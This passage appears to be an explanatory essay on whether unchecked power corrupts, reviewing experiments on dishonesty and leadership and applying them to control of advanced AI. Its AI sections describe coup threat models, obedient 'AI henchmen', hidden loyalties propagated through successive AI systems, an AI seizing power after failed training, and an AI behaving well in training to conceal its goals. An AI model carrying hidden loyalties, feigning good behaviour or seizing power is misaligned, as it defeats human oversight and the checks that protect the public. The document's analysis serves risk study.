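# Does Unchecked Power Corrupt? The Evidence, and What It Means for Whoever Controls Advanced AI

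## What it means to say that power corrupts, and why AI raises the question

Political thinkers have long asked whether holding power makes people worse, and psychologists, economists and historians have tried to test this. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question practical, because some researchers now expect that whoever controls the most capable AI systems could gain more power than any government has had, with nobody able to take it away. Everyone else would then depend on that person having good intentions and keeping them.

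### Acton's letter

The saying that power corrupts comes from a quarrel about popes. Mandell Creighton, a Church of England clergyman, had published volumes of a history of the papacy. According to First Things' *Power and corruption*, the Catholic historian Lord Acton wrote a critical review of them for a journal that Creighton edited. Creighton printed the review but objected in private. Acton replied on 5 April 1887, in a letter in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. He wrote that the popes of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries had built a system of persecution with its own tribunal, officials and laws, and that Creighton had treated them as tolerant and enlightened.

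Creighton thought that people engaged in great affairs deserved special consideration. Acton wanted historians to presume against the powerful, and more strongly the more power a person held, because historians' judgement has to make up for the lack of a trial in court. He then wrote that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

People who quote Acton's line that power tends to corrupt often drop the word "tends". A tendency allows exceptions, so one decent king does not refute him. He left out the qualifier only for absolute power. In the next sentence he adds that "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence and no office, and "still more" once authority adds its own corruption. He therefore believed that some of the badness came before the office and some came from it. In the letter, he gives no way to measure either share. He lays down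 a rule for judging dead rulers and chooses examples to fit it.

Creighton replied four days later, conceding that the morality of men in power is almost always lower than that of the mass of people. But he argued that wrongdoing for the sake of an institution or an idea troubles the wrongdoer's conscience less than private wrongdoing does. He described the popes as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power". Acton's remark was about great men, whereas Creighton thought ordinary people behaved badly because of the positions they held.

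### Three claims in one proverb

Unchecked power is power over others that no court, election, rival, colleague or subordinate can effectively limit or remove. A constitution that nobody enforces is not an effective check. Corruption here means any worsening of a power holder's conduct or aims, whether through self-serving acts at others' expense or goals that drift from those first professed. A ruler who promised elections and now finds reasons to postpone them has become corrupt in this sense, even without taking bribes.

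Power can be unchecked even when it was gained fairly, as it could be for a company that won its position honestly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude AI models to behave, lists tests of legitimate power. One is whether someone gained the power through a fair process, such as winning an election or building a better product, or through fraud and coercion. Another concerns openness. Only the test of accountability, which is whether elections, courts, a free press and oversight bodies can still constrain the power, bears on whether it is unchecked.

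The proverb "power corrupts" combines three explanations of why powerful people behave badly, and they are hard to tell apart. Suppose, for example, that ten villages each keep a grain store. In each village, a headman holds the only key and nobody counts the sacks. An inspector finds that six of the ten headmen are stealing.

Perhaps only two villagers in ten would ever steal from an uncounted store, but those two wanted the key badly and lied to get it. This is a selection effect, in which people inclined to behave badly are more likely to seek and win power. Or perhaps the headmen began as honest as their neighbours, but came to think of the grain as their own after years of holding the key. In that case, power changed them. Or perhaps six villagers in ten would have stolen grain on the first day, but only the headmen ever had the chance. In that case, power revealed a willingness to steal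 that they already had. Social scientists would call both of the last two explanations treatment effects, because holding power caused the theft, either by changing the headmen or by giving them the opportunity.

The inspector would count the same share of thieves under all three explanations, however many villages they visited, but handing out the keys by lot would show which one is right. If selection explains the thefts, the share of thieves among the new headmen falls to two in ten. If power changes people, the share starts at two in ten and rises over the years. If power reveals what people were already like, the share is six in ten from the first day. The inspector could also leave each villager alone with an uncounted sack before they receive the key and again after they give it back. Only those whom the office had changed would take more the second time.

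The ideal test of whether power corrupts would assign real offices by lottery and remove the checks on them. No one does this, so researchers rely on approximations. They can assign power at random in experiments, though usually only a little of it and for an hour or so. They can also follow the same officeholder over time, or compare people who barely won office with people who barely lost.

The three explanations call for different remedies. If the only problem were that corruptible people are more likely to gain power, careful vetting would be enough, and a good person could safely hold any amount of it. If power changes people, vetting becomes less reliable the longer someone holds power. If power reveals what people were already like, a clean record proves little, because people who behaved well only under supervision have one too. This last point matters most for AI, because whoever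 ends up in control of the most capable systems will have built their reputation while constrained by laws, competitors, boards and employees who could quit.

### How a lead in AI could remove the checks

Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including strategy, weapons design and persuasion. The leading AI actor is the company, government, small group or person in control of the most capable systems. Someone always leads, and a lead alone is not alarming. It becomes a decisive advantage when its holder could overcome all opposition and nobody could force them to give up power. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* sets the bar at complete world domination, which may require much more than the power to destroy. A nuclear state, for example, can devastate its rivals but cannot govern them or stop them from retaliating.

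A short lead could turn into dominance if growth itself speeds up, as it might once AI does the research that improves AI. If everyone's output doubles each year, an actor one year ahead stays twice as large as its follower. But when growth accelerates, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger even if all the actors are on the same path, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If output doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, an actor one year ahead is first two, then four, then eight times as large as its follower. The leader could make this temporary gap permanent by using it to seize sources of power that nobody has yet exploited.

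What the leader could do with such systems depends on which orders they would follow. Obedient AI carries out the wishes of whoever controls it and does not act on moral values of its own. Cullen O'Keefe, speaking on a Lawfare podcast, used the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are perfectly loyal to their principal and willing to break the law for that person. In a Lawfare article, O'Keefe and a co-author set out the alternative of training government AI to refuse actions that violate core constitutional and criminal law. Similarly, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even when Anthropic itself makes the request. Developers can therefore choose whether to make AI obedient, and if someone gains a decisive advantage through obedient AI, only their own character restrains them.

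### AI-enabled coups

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how someone might use advanced AI to seize power. The AI they consider surpasses top human experts at the skills needed for a coup, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies, where coups have been rare, would also be at risk. They name three risk factors.

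One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, which could come about without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, a head of state presses for robot soldiers to obey the commander-in-chief while tensions with a rival power are rising. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. In another, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits on a system that will replace senior staff, and managers refuse because the limits would hurt productivity. Leaders have everyday reasons to want loyal tools. It is also hard to specify in advance what an AI system should do in situations such as two authorities disagreeing about what the constitution allows.

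An AI's loyalty could also be secret. A chief executive who had replaced the company's engineers with AI could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems would pass it on to their successors, until armies and ministries were using AI that carried it. Researchers have already built models with hidden objectives, although *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Detection would be harder if one company were so far ahead that only its own staff, or its own AI, had the skill to inspect its products.

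The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. Companies will probably keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public, and for good reasons, but a chief executive or head of state could demand unmonitored access to them. Even a short period of exclusive access might give that person a large advantage. Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring three years of progress at recent rates, roughly the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT. The estimate is one researcher's judgement about a process that nobody had observed, and exclusive access is much less dangerous if it is too high.

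All three routes bypass people who could refuse an order. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, whom Anthropic calls the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always required. In South Korea, some of these people resisted when President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent special forces to the National Assembly. According to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025), a colonel in the Capital Defense Command refused the troops' helicopters entry to Seoul's airspace three times, delaying them by more than 40 minutes. A commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* recounts that other soldiers and police obeyed half-heartedly while citizens gathered to protest. Within two and a half hours of the declaration, the Assembly demanded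 an end to martial law, according to Just Security. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and a criminal court convicted him in February 2026.

The colonel cited the mission's lack of clear objectives, not the constitution. Some of the protection that human subordinates provide comes from ordinary confusion, delay and requests for proper orders, and a fleet of obedient drones would provide none of this protection.

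Human refusal is also unreliable. 80,000 Hours cites coups that succeeded with 60 troops in Dahomey in 1967 and with 10 soldiers in Ghana in 1981. Small forces can win when nobody else intervenes, so a plotter might not need to automate a whole army. Once in power, a ruler with obedient AI could replace even the allies who had helped, and strikes would no longer stop any work the regime needed. Forethought recommends safeguards such as audits for secret loyalties and wider sharing of capabilities, and thinks they could make the risk very low.

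### Concentration without a coup

Power could also become concentrated in a few hands while every institution kept operating, as Hadshar describes in 80,000 Hours' article. Today a government has a selfish reason to look after its citizens, because healthy, educated people work more productively and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would lose that reason, and ordinary people would lose their main source of leverage, the ability to withhold their labour. Large projects would also no longer need many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and each of them could in principle have quit.

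In this account, events might also move too fast for people without the best AI to follow, and the AI advisers they relied on might favour the companies that built them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a possible future in which the United States still holds elections. Parties pick candidates with the help of biased AI systems, and voters choose whoever offers the best handouts. Voters are content because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

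None of this is certain. Rivals may catch up, AI research may not accelerate as much as some expect, and people who hold power now will fight to keep it. Hadshar notes that one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world combined only if it started with more than half of world output, gave up gains from trade and kept its technology from spreading. Hadshar still thinks extreme concentration of power is likely enough to be very concerning.

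Concentrated power does not settle the outcome either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably warns that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power must explain how the influence becomes harmful and why correction fails. The coup analysis explains fairly well why correction would fail. Hadshar gives two reasons to expect harm. People willing to seize power may have other bad traits, which is a selection effect. And well-meaning people whose position was secure would have no incentive to go on serving others. Hadshar heads the second reason "Power corrupts", yet it requires no change of character, only the chance to stop being considerate without consequences. Some dispute even that reason, arguing that a ruler with nothing to fear has less reason to be cruel.

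At least seven causes could make a power holder act worse, and a decisive advantage would not affect them all in the same way:

- People inclined to abuse power may seek it harder and win it more often.
- The experience of power may itself weaken restraint and concern for others.
- Long tenure with little accountability may wear down habits that held at first.
- Flatterers may cut rulers off from the truth about their own conduct and its results.
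- Fear of overthrow may drive rulers to repression.
- Rulers who no longer need their subjects' work, taxes or support may stop serving them.
- Belief in a great cause may seem to justify any means of advancing it.

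## Whether the wrong people seek and win power

A selection effect can arise both in who seeks power and in who wins it. Suppose that 10% of people are ruthless, meaning that they would readily harm others for their own gain. If ruthless people are twice as likely to compete for an office, and twice as likely to win when they do, they are four times as likely as anyone else to hold it. They would then make up 31% of officeholders, even if power changed nobody. Screening can offset this effect. If ruthless people were still twice as likely to compete, but voters or colleagues were half as likely to choose a ruthless candidate as a decent one, the share would fall back to 10%.

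### Dominance and dishonesty

Psychologists call a tendency to be forceful and fearless with other people in pursuit of power and advantage "trait dominance." It is a personality trait, so a person with no authority can have a lot of it. In *Cheating at the Top*, Kim and Guinote (2021) asked whether dominance or actual power better predicts dishonesty. They measured dominance with a questionnaire that included statements like "Others know it is better to let me have my way."

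In the first study, students threw a die twice in private and received a raffle ticket for every point they reported. Nobody could identify an individual liar, but if dominant students report higher throws on average than others, some of them are probably lying. In the second study, employees needed a total of at least 14 from five virtual throws to qualify for a better-paid task. The researchers had fixed the total at 12, so the 35% who claimed 14 or more were lying.

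In the third study, students completed a measure of dominance and, a week later, were randomly assigned to be the manager or assistant of an imaginary art gallery. They then worked on some puzzles on which they were tempted to cheat, and rated how acceptable they found various excuses for cutting corners. In the fourth, working adults wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. They then earned a bonus for each puzzle they claimed to have solved, although half were unsolvable. In the fifth, members of local Facebook groups reported how often they had broken Covid-19 lockdown rules in spring 2020.

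| Study | Participants | Measure of dishonesty | Correlation with dominance | Correlation with power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 students | Reported dice throws | 0.26 | Not measured |
| 2 | 179 employees | False claim to have qualified | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 141 students | Acceptance of excuses | 0.22 | −0.15 (not significant) |
| 4 | 178 working adults | Puzzles falsely claimed | 0.18 | 0.08 (not significant) |
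| 5 | 664 adults, 500 of them in work | Lockdown rule-breaking | 0.14 | 0.09 |

More dominant people were more dishonest in every study, but the link was weak. A correlation of 0.26 means that dominance accounts for about 7% of the variation in dishonesty between people, and a correlation of 0.14 means about 2%. Power had no consistent relationship with dishonesty. People who supervised others at work were more dishonest in the second and fifth studies, but they were also more dominant. Once Kim and Guinote took dominance into account, the link between power and dishonesty was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that if power seems to corrupt, it is because dominant people are overrepresented in positions of power.

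Their results support a weaker conclusion. Controlling for dominance reduced the estimated effect of power by only about 17% in the second study and 15% in the fifth. The effect was no longer statistically significant, but most of the association remained. Both studies also measured dominance in people who already had authority, so years of supervising others could have made them more forceful. The third study avoids that problem by measuring dominance first, but the researchers assigned the power themselves, so nobody had to compete for it.

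There is better evidence that dominant people want power. In the third study, they enjoyed being manager more than other students did, and disliked being assistant. Whether they win power depends on who chooses. Kim and Guinote cite research on the British civil service in which managers were more dominant than the general public, and senior managers were the most dominant. By contrast, *When Power Turns Toxic* (Scientific American, 2017) reports that members of an American college sorority gossiped about domineering women, and that influence went to those who looked out for the group.

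### Who goes into public service

There is some evidence that people who cheat at dice for small sums also abuse their office. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) gave a dice task to 165 government nurses in the Indian state of Karnataka. Hanna and another colleague had checked these nurses' attendance at random over two years in an earlier experiment. Nurses who reported above-average dice scores were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

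Hanna and Wang gave the same task to 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, and students who behaved generously in another game were less likely to want one. India selects its civil servants mainly by examination, which would not have helped screen out dishonest applicants, because dishonesty predicted job preferences equally well among more and less able students.

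In Denmark the pattern was the other way round. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. The students thought of a number, watched a die roll on screen, and then reported which number they had thought of. They won money if it matched, and did this 40 times. An honest player matches one roll in six, so the researchers could estimate how often each student cheated:

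cheat rate = 6/5 × (reported matches / 40 − 1/6)

A student who reports 40 matches has a cheat rate of 1, and one who reports six or seven has a rate of about 0. The average student reported 20.7 matches, a rate of 0.42. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers had an average rate of 0.36, compared with 0.46 for the others.

Pay explains part of the contrast with India. Starting salaries for these Danish students were about 5,000 kroner a month higher in the private sector, whereas many countries with serious corruption pay officials more than private employers do. Students who cared most about pay cheated more and were less interested in public service, while those who gave more to charity cheated less and were more interested. When Barfort and colleagues asked students to choose between government and private jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher government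 pay attracted more of the students who cheated. Once government jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner a month more than private ones, the students who chose them were less honest than those who chose private jobs.

Corruption may also reinforce itself by attracting dishonest people, who gain more from a post where colleagues take bribes and nobody objects. Barfort and colleagues thought this plausible but could not test it. *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries* (Gans-Morse, 2022) found evidence consistent with it in Ukraine, where students at an elite law academy who hoped to become judges, prosecutors or investigators were more willing to cheat and bribe than those who wanted to go into private practice. But *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread* (Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues, 2021) found that students at two Russian universities who wanted government careers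 cheated and bribed less than their peers, and were more altruistic. If people like them become corrupt officials, the job must have changed them or given them the opportunity.

Most of this research measures what students want rather than whom governments hire. *Public Sector Honesty and Corruption*, a field study of workers in 40 countries, found no overall difference in honesty between the public and private sectors, although individual countries differed a good deal. Its results did not support the idea that selection explains corruption. Public office therefore does not consistently attract dishonest people. They seem to go wherever they can make the most money, which in some countries is in government.

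Political competition in Sweden favours able people. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked records of Swedish candidates to the tests men took at military enlistment, usually at 18. Army psychologists had scored the men's intelligence and leadership potential from 1 to 9. Candidates who failed to win a council seat scored slightly above the population average, elected councillors scored higher, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. Mayors were 1.3 points above the average man in intelligence and more than a point above in leadership potential. Politicians also outscored their own siblings by a wide margin, so family privilege cannot explain the result.

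Swedish parties decide who appears on the ballot and in what order, and they seem to promote abler people. Sweden shows that a contest for power can reward good qualities when the people running it look for them. But none of these tests measured honesty. The leadership score reflects qualities such as emotional stability and social maturity, which a self-serving politician could also have, and an able ruler with bad intentions is more dangerous than an incompetent one.

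### Dark traits in leaders

The people who would do the most harm with unchecked power may be too rare to show up in studies of ordinary students. Psychologists group three traits as the "dark triad": narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (callousness and a lack of remorse), and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain). People who score high on all three tend to score low on honesty and humility, according to Scientific American.

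Narcissism and psychopathy help people only a little in becoming ordinary leaders. In *Narcissism and Leadership* (2015), Emily Grijalva and colleagues pooled earlier research and found a correlation of about 0.16 between narcissism and becoming a leader, possibly because many narcissists are outgoing. In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019), Karen Landay and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.07 for psychopathy, and people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly less effective as leaders. On these figures, the typical manager is not close to being a psychopath.

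David Althaus and Tobias Baumann focus on much rarer people. In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), they argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao probably combined the dark triad with sadism, and that such people have done enormous damage once in power. The most dangerous would have enough self-control to hide what they are like while they rise. Althaus and Baumann worry that advanced technology could let such a ruler do lasting harm to the whole world. They propose developing hard-to-fake tests of malevolence.

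The claim that malevolent people are especially good at winning absolute power rests on a few terrible examples rather than on a comparison with equally ambitious people who failed. The examples are also hard to interpret. Psychologists never tested Stalin as a young man. Anyone who diagnoses him now knows what he went on to do, and decades of power may have produced some of the traits they see. Still, the weak correlation between malevolent traits and promotion among managers does not refute the claim. A trait might help a great deal in a struggle where the losers are shot, even if it barely helps someone become head of a department.

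### Who would seize power with AI

In 2025 Tom Davidson applied the idea of selection to AI in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that when people imagine somebody using AI to take over the world, they should picture the kind of person who would do it rather than a person of average decency, because most people would not do it.

Suppose the same 100 people are all in a position to seize power with AI, and 10 of them are ruthless. If 30% of the ruthless people would do it, and only 1% of the other 90, then on average 3 ruthless people and 0.9 decent ones would seize power. A person picked at random from the 100 has a 10% chance of being ruthless, but for a person who seized power the chance is 3 in 3.9, or about 77%. These rates are invented, but the chance rises whenever ruthless people are more willing to seize power than others.

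Davidson then compares this person with an AI that seizes power on its own. He expects future AI systems to behave better than a randomly chosen human, because evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness in people, whereas developers can reward AI for being kind and honest. But an AI that seized power would not be typical either, because its takeover would mean that its training had failed in some way. The values an AI might have also vary more widely than human values, so an AI bad enough to seize power could be far worse than a human who did so.

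Davidson thinks this counts only moderately against the AI, because whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect laws and other people's freedom. Developers might succeed in giving an AI mostly good aims even if they fail to make it accept human control, while a human who seized power might well be self-obsessed, vengeful or sadistic. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human who listened to AI advice could avoid them too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

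He gives no data on the personalities of people who seize power, and he concedes that his view of AI may be too optimistic. Much of future systems' training could reward finishing tasks, with little of it rewarding kindness. Readers on the online forum LessWrong raised the same objection in the comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that a sufficiently clever AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, so its good behaviour would reveal little about them. The same problem arises in judging the goals of a chief executive who has only ever worked under supervision.

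Another commenter thought that an AI in control was much more likely than a human to cause human extinction, because almost no competent human wants that. An opponent replied that past conquerors were sometimes kind because they needed other people's cooperation, and that nobody has yet ruled without needing it. This disagreement matters for choosing between the two dangers, but Davidson could still be right about what sort of human would seize power even if an AI takeover would be worse.

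The stronger objection to his view is that AI could change which traits help people win power. Past dictators had to build factions, outmanoeuvre rivals and frighten people into obedience, which suited those who enjoyed dominating others. In online debate, critics have suggested that a takeover using AI might depend less on these skills and more on technical foresight and an understanding of how much was at stake. A person with those strengths would not necessarily have worse values than the average human, although the average is not a high standard.

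Suppose that many decent people saw what was coming and decided to seize power before somebody worse did, so that 10% of them would act instead of 1%. The expected number of seizures by decent people would rise from 0.9 to 9. The chance that a usurper was ruthless would fall from 77% to 25%, which is still two and a half times the share of ruthless people in the original group. The result depends heavily on how often decent people would seize power, which nobody knows.

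Someone who sees the opportunity early isn't necessarily kind, and must still be willing to take it. AI would also remove a form of screening. A Swedish politician has to satisfy a party, and even a dictator needs followers who can tolerate him. Someone with enough obedient AI would need nobody's approval. Charm and menace would become less useful, but other people would lose their chance to keep a bad candidate out.

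All of this concerns people who seize power, but someone could also gain a decisive advantage by running the company that built the best AI. There would then be no seizure to reveal their character. Because they would have had to win a race, they would also be less randomly selected than hereditary monarchs were. Kim and Guinote cite evidence that groups favour dominant leaders most when competing with other groups and when the future feels uncertain. Both conditions apply to companies racing to build advanced AI. That is a reason to expect their leaders to be more dominant than most people, and perhaps a little less honest, but it is not evidence that they are malevolent.

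## What people do when experimenters give them power at random

Experimenters can hand out small amounts of power at random. When a coin toss decides who leads and who follows, people who want power, or who are charming or dominant, are no more likely to get it than anyone else. If the people given more power still behave worse, the power must have caused the difference.

A coin toss balances the groups only on average, so an experiment with a handful of people proves little. Random assignment also cannot show whether power changed the leaders or only revealed what they were already like.

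### Managers and prison guards

The psychologist David Kipnis ran an early experiment of this kind, *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), in which 28 business students managed workers from a distance. Half of them could raise pay, cut pay or transfer workers, while the other half could only use persuasion. According to MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*, the managers with these powers relied on persuasion in only 16% of their 198 attempts to influence a worker. This is weaker evidence of corruption than it seems, because the other managers had no alternative to persuasion and offering a raise isn't corrupt.

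The managers' opinions of their workers are more revealing. Managers with powers rated their workers lower than managers without powers did, and those who had tried to influence their workers more often gave lower ratings. Managers with powers also tended to attribute the workers' effort to things like pay, while those without were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. A manager who can dock someone's pay may come to see that person's effort as the manager's own doing. Of the managers with powers, 35% wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke afterwards, compared with 79% of the others. But each group had only 14 managers, so these percentages represent 5 and 11 people.

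Forty years after Kipnis's experiment, MacLellan, an undergraduate in Halifax, Canada, found no published replication and attempted a small one. Seven students emailed instructions to two fictitious workers who were supposedly solving Sudoku puzzles next door. Four of the students could raise or cut pay by two dollars, or fire a worker. Only one of them threatened a pay cut, and MacLellan suggested that people had come to find blatant use of power less acceptable. But all four offered raises, which Kipnis had counted as a use of power. Three of the seven students also openly doubted that the workers existed. The attempt neither confirms nor undermines Kipnis's results.

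In the much more famous Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo recruited 24 young men, randomly made half of them guards and half prisoners, and paid them $15 a day, according to Retraction Watch's *Should Zimbardo’s Stanford Prison Experiment be retracted?* The guards made prisoners do push-ups, sleep on concrete and go without the toilet. Zimbardo had planned to run the experiment for two weeks but stopped it after six days. He and his colleagues concluded that the guards' aggression followed naturally from wearing the uniform and using the power that came with it.

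But the guards had been given a good idea of what the experimenters wanted. Reicher and Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, quote a briefing in which Zimbardo told the guards they could create boredom and some fear, and that the prisoners would have no privacy or freedom of action. Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, searched the archives, interviewed 15 participants and found further reasons to doubt the study's scientific merit. The archives include an 18-minute recording of the prison's "warden" talking to a reluctant guard, which In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’* describes as perhaps the most revealing evidence. In Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment*, researchers who had studied the tapes concluded that the role of guard alone had not made people cruel.

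Even with this coaching, only some of the guards exploited their power. Others were tough but fair, and some sided with the prisoners. When other researchers ran a similar prison in 1979 and trained the guards to respect the prisoners, there was far less aggression.

In 2001 Reicher and Haslam set up a mock prison, which the BBC filmed. They assigned five men to be guards and ten to be prisoners for eight days. The guards had to keep the prison running, but according to FORRT's *Stanford Prison Experiment*, nobody told them how to behave. The guards never identified with their role and were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overcame them. The men then set up a commune of equals. When it began to fail, a few of them, mostly former prisoners, planned to take over and impose a harsher regime than the first.

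The BBC study shows that people do not automatically become tyrants when someone puts them in charge. It cannot show much more, because the men knew they were on camera. Each study also observed only one prison, where the guards influenced one another, so the guards cannot be counted as independent tests of what power does to a person. The Stanford experiment is not good evidence that power corrupts, because nobody can separate the effect of power from the effect of the instructions.

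When participants guess what an experimenter expects and act accordingly, psychologists call the result a demand effect. Sturm and Antonakis (2014) argue in *Interpersonal Power* that this problem affects much of the research on power, including power priming, in which people only imagine or remember having power. Telling participants to act as managers also hints at how they should behave. Studies of real officeholders avoid demand effects but cannot easily rule out selection effects.

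### A game with real money

To avoid both problems, researchers in Lausanne gave randomly chosen people real control over other people's money. Their paper, *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), defines power as having the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others. They measured it by how many followers a leader had and how many options the leader could choose from.

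Their first study involved 478 business students, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and either three options or four, and made a single anonymous decision about how to pay everyone. The followers were in the same room but had no say. The instructions described the options only by number and payoff in points, with 100 points worth $5.60, and labelled the first option as the default. Leaders did not know that others had more or less power than they did, so they were unlikely to guess what the study was about.

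| Option | Leader receives | A single follower receives | Each of three followers receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

A leader who chooses the antisocial option over the default gains 50 points, and the followers lose 60 in total. With the very antisocial option, the leader gains 150 and the followers lose 180. However much power the leader has, the followers lose 6 points for every 5 the leader gains, so the group as a whole ends up with fewer points.

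According to the researchers' statistical model, leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of choosing an antisocial option. The chance rose to 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

### How power could weaken a norm

Bendahan and colleagues had a theory of why this would happen, which they expressed as a formula. A leader starts with an amount L and decides how far to go in taking more, which the formula calls x. Each unit of x gives the leader l and costs the followers a larger amount between them. There is also a social norm, n, which is the highest x that people consider justified. Going beyond it troubles the leader's conscience, at a cost of c per unit, and c depends on the leader's power, p. The leader's satisfaction is:

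U(x) = L + l·x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

The last term is zero until the leader goes beyond the norm. The theory's main assumption is that c falls as power rises, because powerful people pay less attention to norms and to the effects of their decisions on others.

Suppose each unit is worth 5 points to the leader. A leader with little power might feel discomfort equivalent to losing 7 points for each unit taken beyond the norm. Taking an extra unit would leave this leader 2 points worse off, so the leader stops at the norm. If more power reduces the discomfort to 4 points, each extra unit leaves the leader 1 point better off, and the leader takes as much as the options allow. A moderate drop in discomfort is therefore enough to move a leader from full compliance to taking the maximum, even though the leader is no greedier than before and still knows what the norm is.

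Real people probably behave less abruptly. If each further step past the norm caused more discomfort than the last, many leaders would stop somewhere in between. Bendahan and colleagues note that this version of the theory would also explain why extra followers and an extra option together had more effect than an extra option alone. But they never measured anyone's discomfort, and other theories might also fit the leaders' choices.

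### Fifteen decisions

In the second study, the students first said what a responsible leader should do. Of the 270 who answered, 81% chose the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3.33% the antisocial one. The researchers announced these results before the game began, so every leader knew what the others thought was right. If anything, this put pressure on them to behave well.

The 168 leaders in the analysis then made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. Each began with one follower and three options. They could take 100 points and give the follower 70, give them both 90, or take 150 and leave the follower 10. For 96 leaders, nothing changed after that. The other 72, chosen at random, gained two more followers in the second stage. In the third stage they also gained a fourth option, which paid them 250 and left each follower with 10. Leaders earned $59 on average and at most $98.

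The table shows the estimated chance that a leader would choose an antisocial option in all five rounds of a stage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders who gained power | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Leaders whose power stayed the same | 14% | 13% | 15% |

The groups already differed a little in the first stage, before anyone had gained power. After that, only one group got worse. Most of the change came with the fourth option. The increase after leaders gained two followers was smaller and fell just short of statistical significance.

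Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would choose the default or the prosocial option. Among them, 81% of those who gained power chose an antisocial option at least once in the last two stages, as did 53% of those whose power had not grown. Even the leaders whose power had not grown had complete control over one person's pay, so the experiment compares people who had some power with people who had more, and it had no powerless group.

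The leaders who gained no extra power had 15 chances to take other people's money, and they took no more at the end than at the beginning. Holding power for longer did not make them worse, at least within a single session, but the other leaders got worse when their power increased.

Seven weeks before the game, the students had completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. Honest leaders made fewer antisocial choices at first, but their behaviour deteriorated about as much as anyone else's when they gained power. Bendahan and colleagues concluded that honesty did not protect leaders from corruption, which is slightly too strong. Across all the leaders, the correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the third, so honest people still behaved somewhat better at the end. A study of this size could also miss a modest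 protective effect. The result does show that someone who has behaved well with a little power may behave worse with more.

The researchers also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Gaining power made leaders behave worse whether their testosterone was high or low, but the effect was more than twice as large among those with high levels. This held after the researchers allowed for differences between men and women. Testosterone made no clear difference to leaders whose power stayed the same. The researchers did not assign testosterone at random, though, so another trait that tends to go with it may be responsible.

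### Moral reasoning and behaviour

In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues tested whether power changes how people think about right and wrong even when they have nothing to gain. The study used 445 business students, 177 of whom became leaders, and the same payoffs as the first Lausanne study, in euros. Leaders learned how many followers and options they had, then took a test of moral reasoning before deciding how to pay everyone.

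The test described three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. For each, the leaders rated 12 considerations and ranked the four that mattered most to their decision. Some considerations appealed to self-interest, some to social approval or the law, and some to justice and the good of everyone. Psychologists call this last kind principled reasoning, and a leader's score was the percentage of weight they gave to it.

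The researchers analysed 149 leaders after excluding those who had failed checks on the test or whose sessions were too small to keep them anonymous. The average moral reasoning score was 39, and leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 points lower than those with one, a moderate difference of about half a standard deviation. Having more followers did not make leaders more selfish when they divided the money. Having a fourth option did, but it did not affect their moral reasoning.

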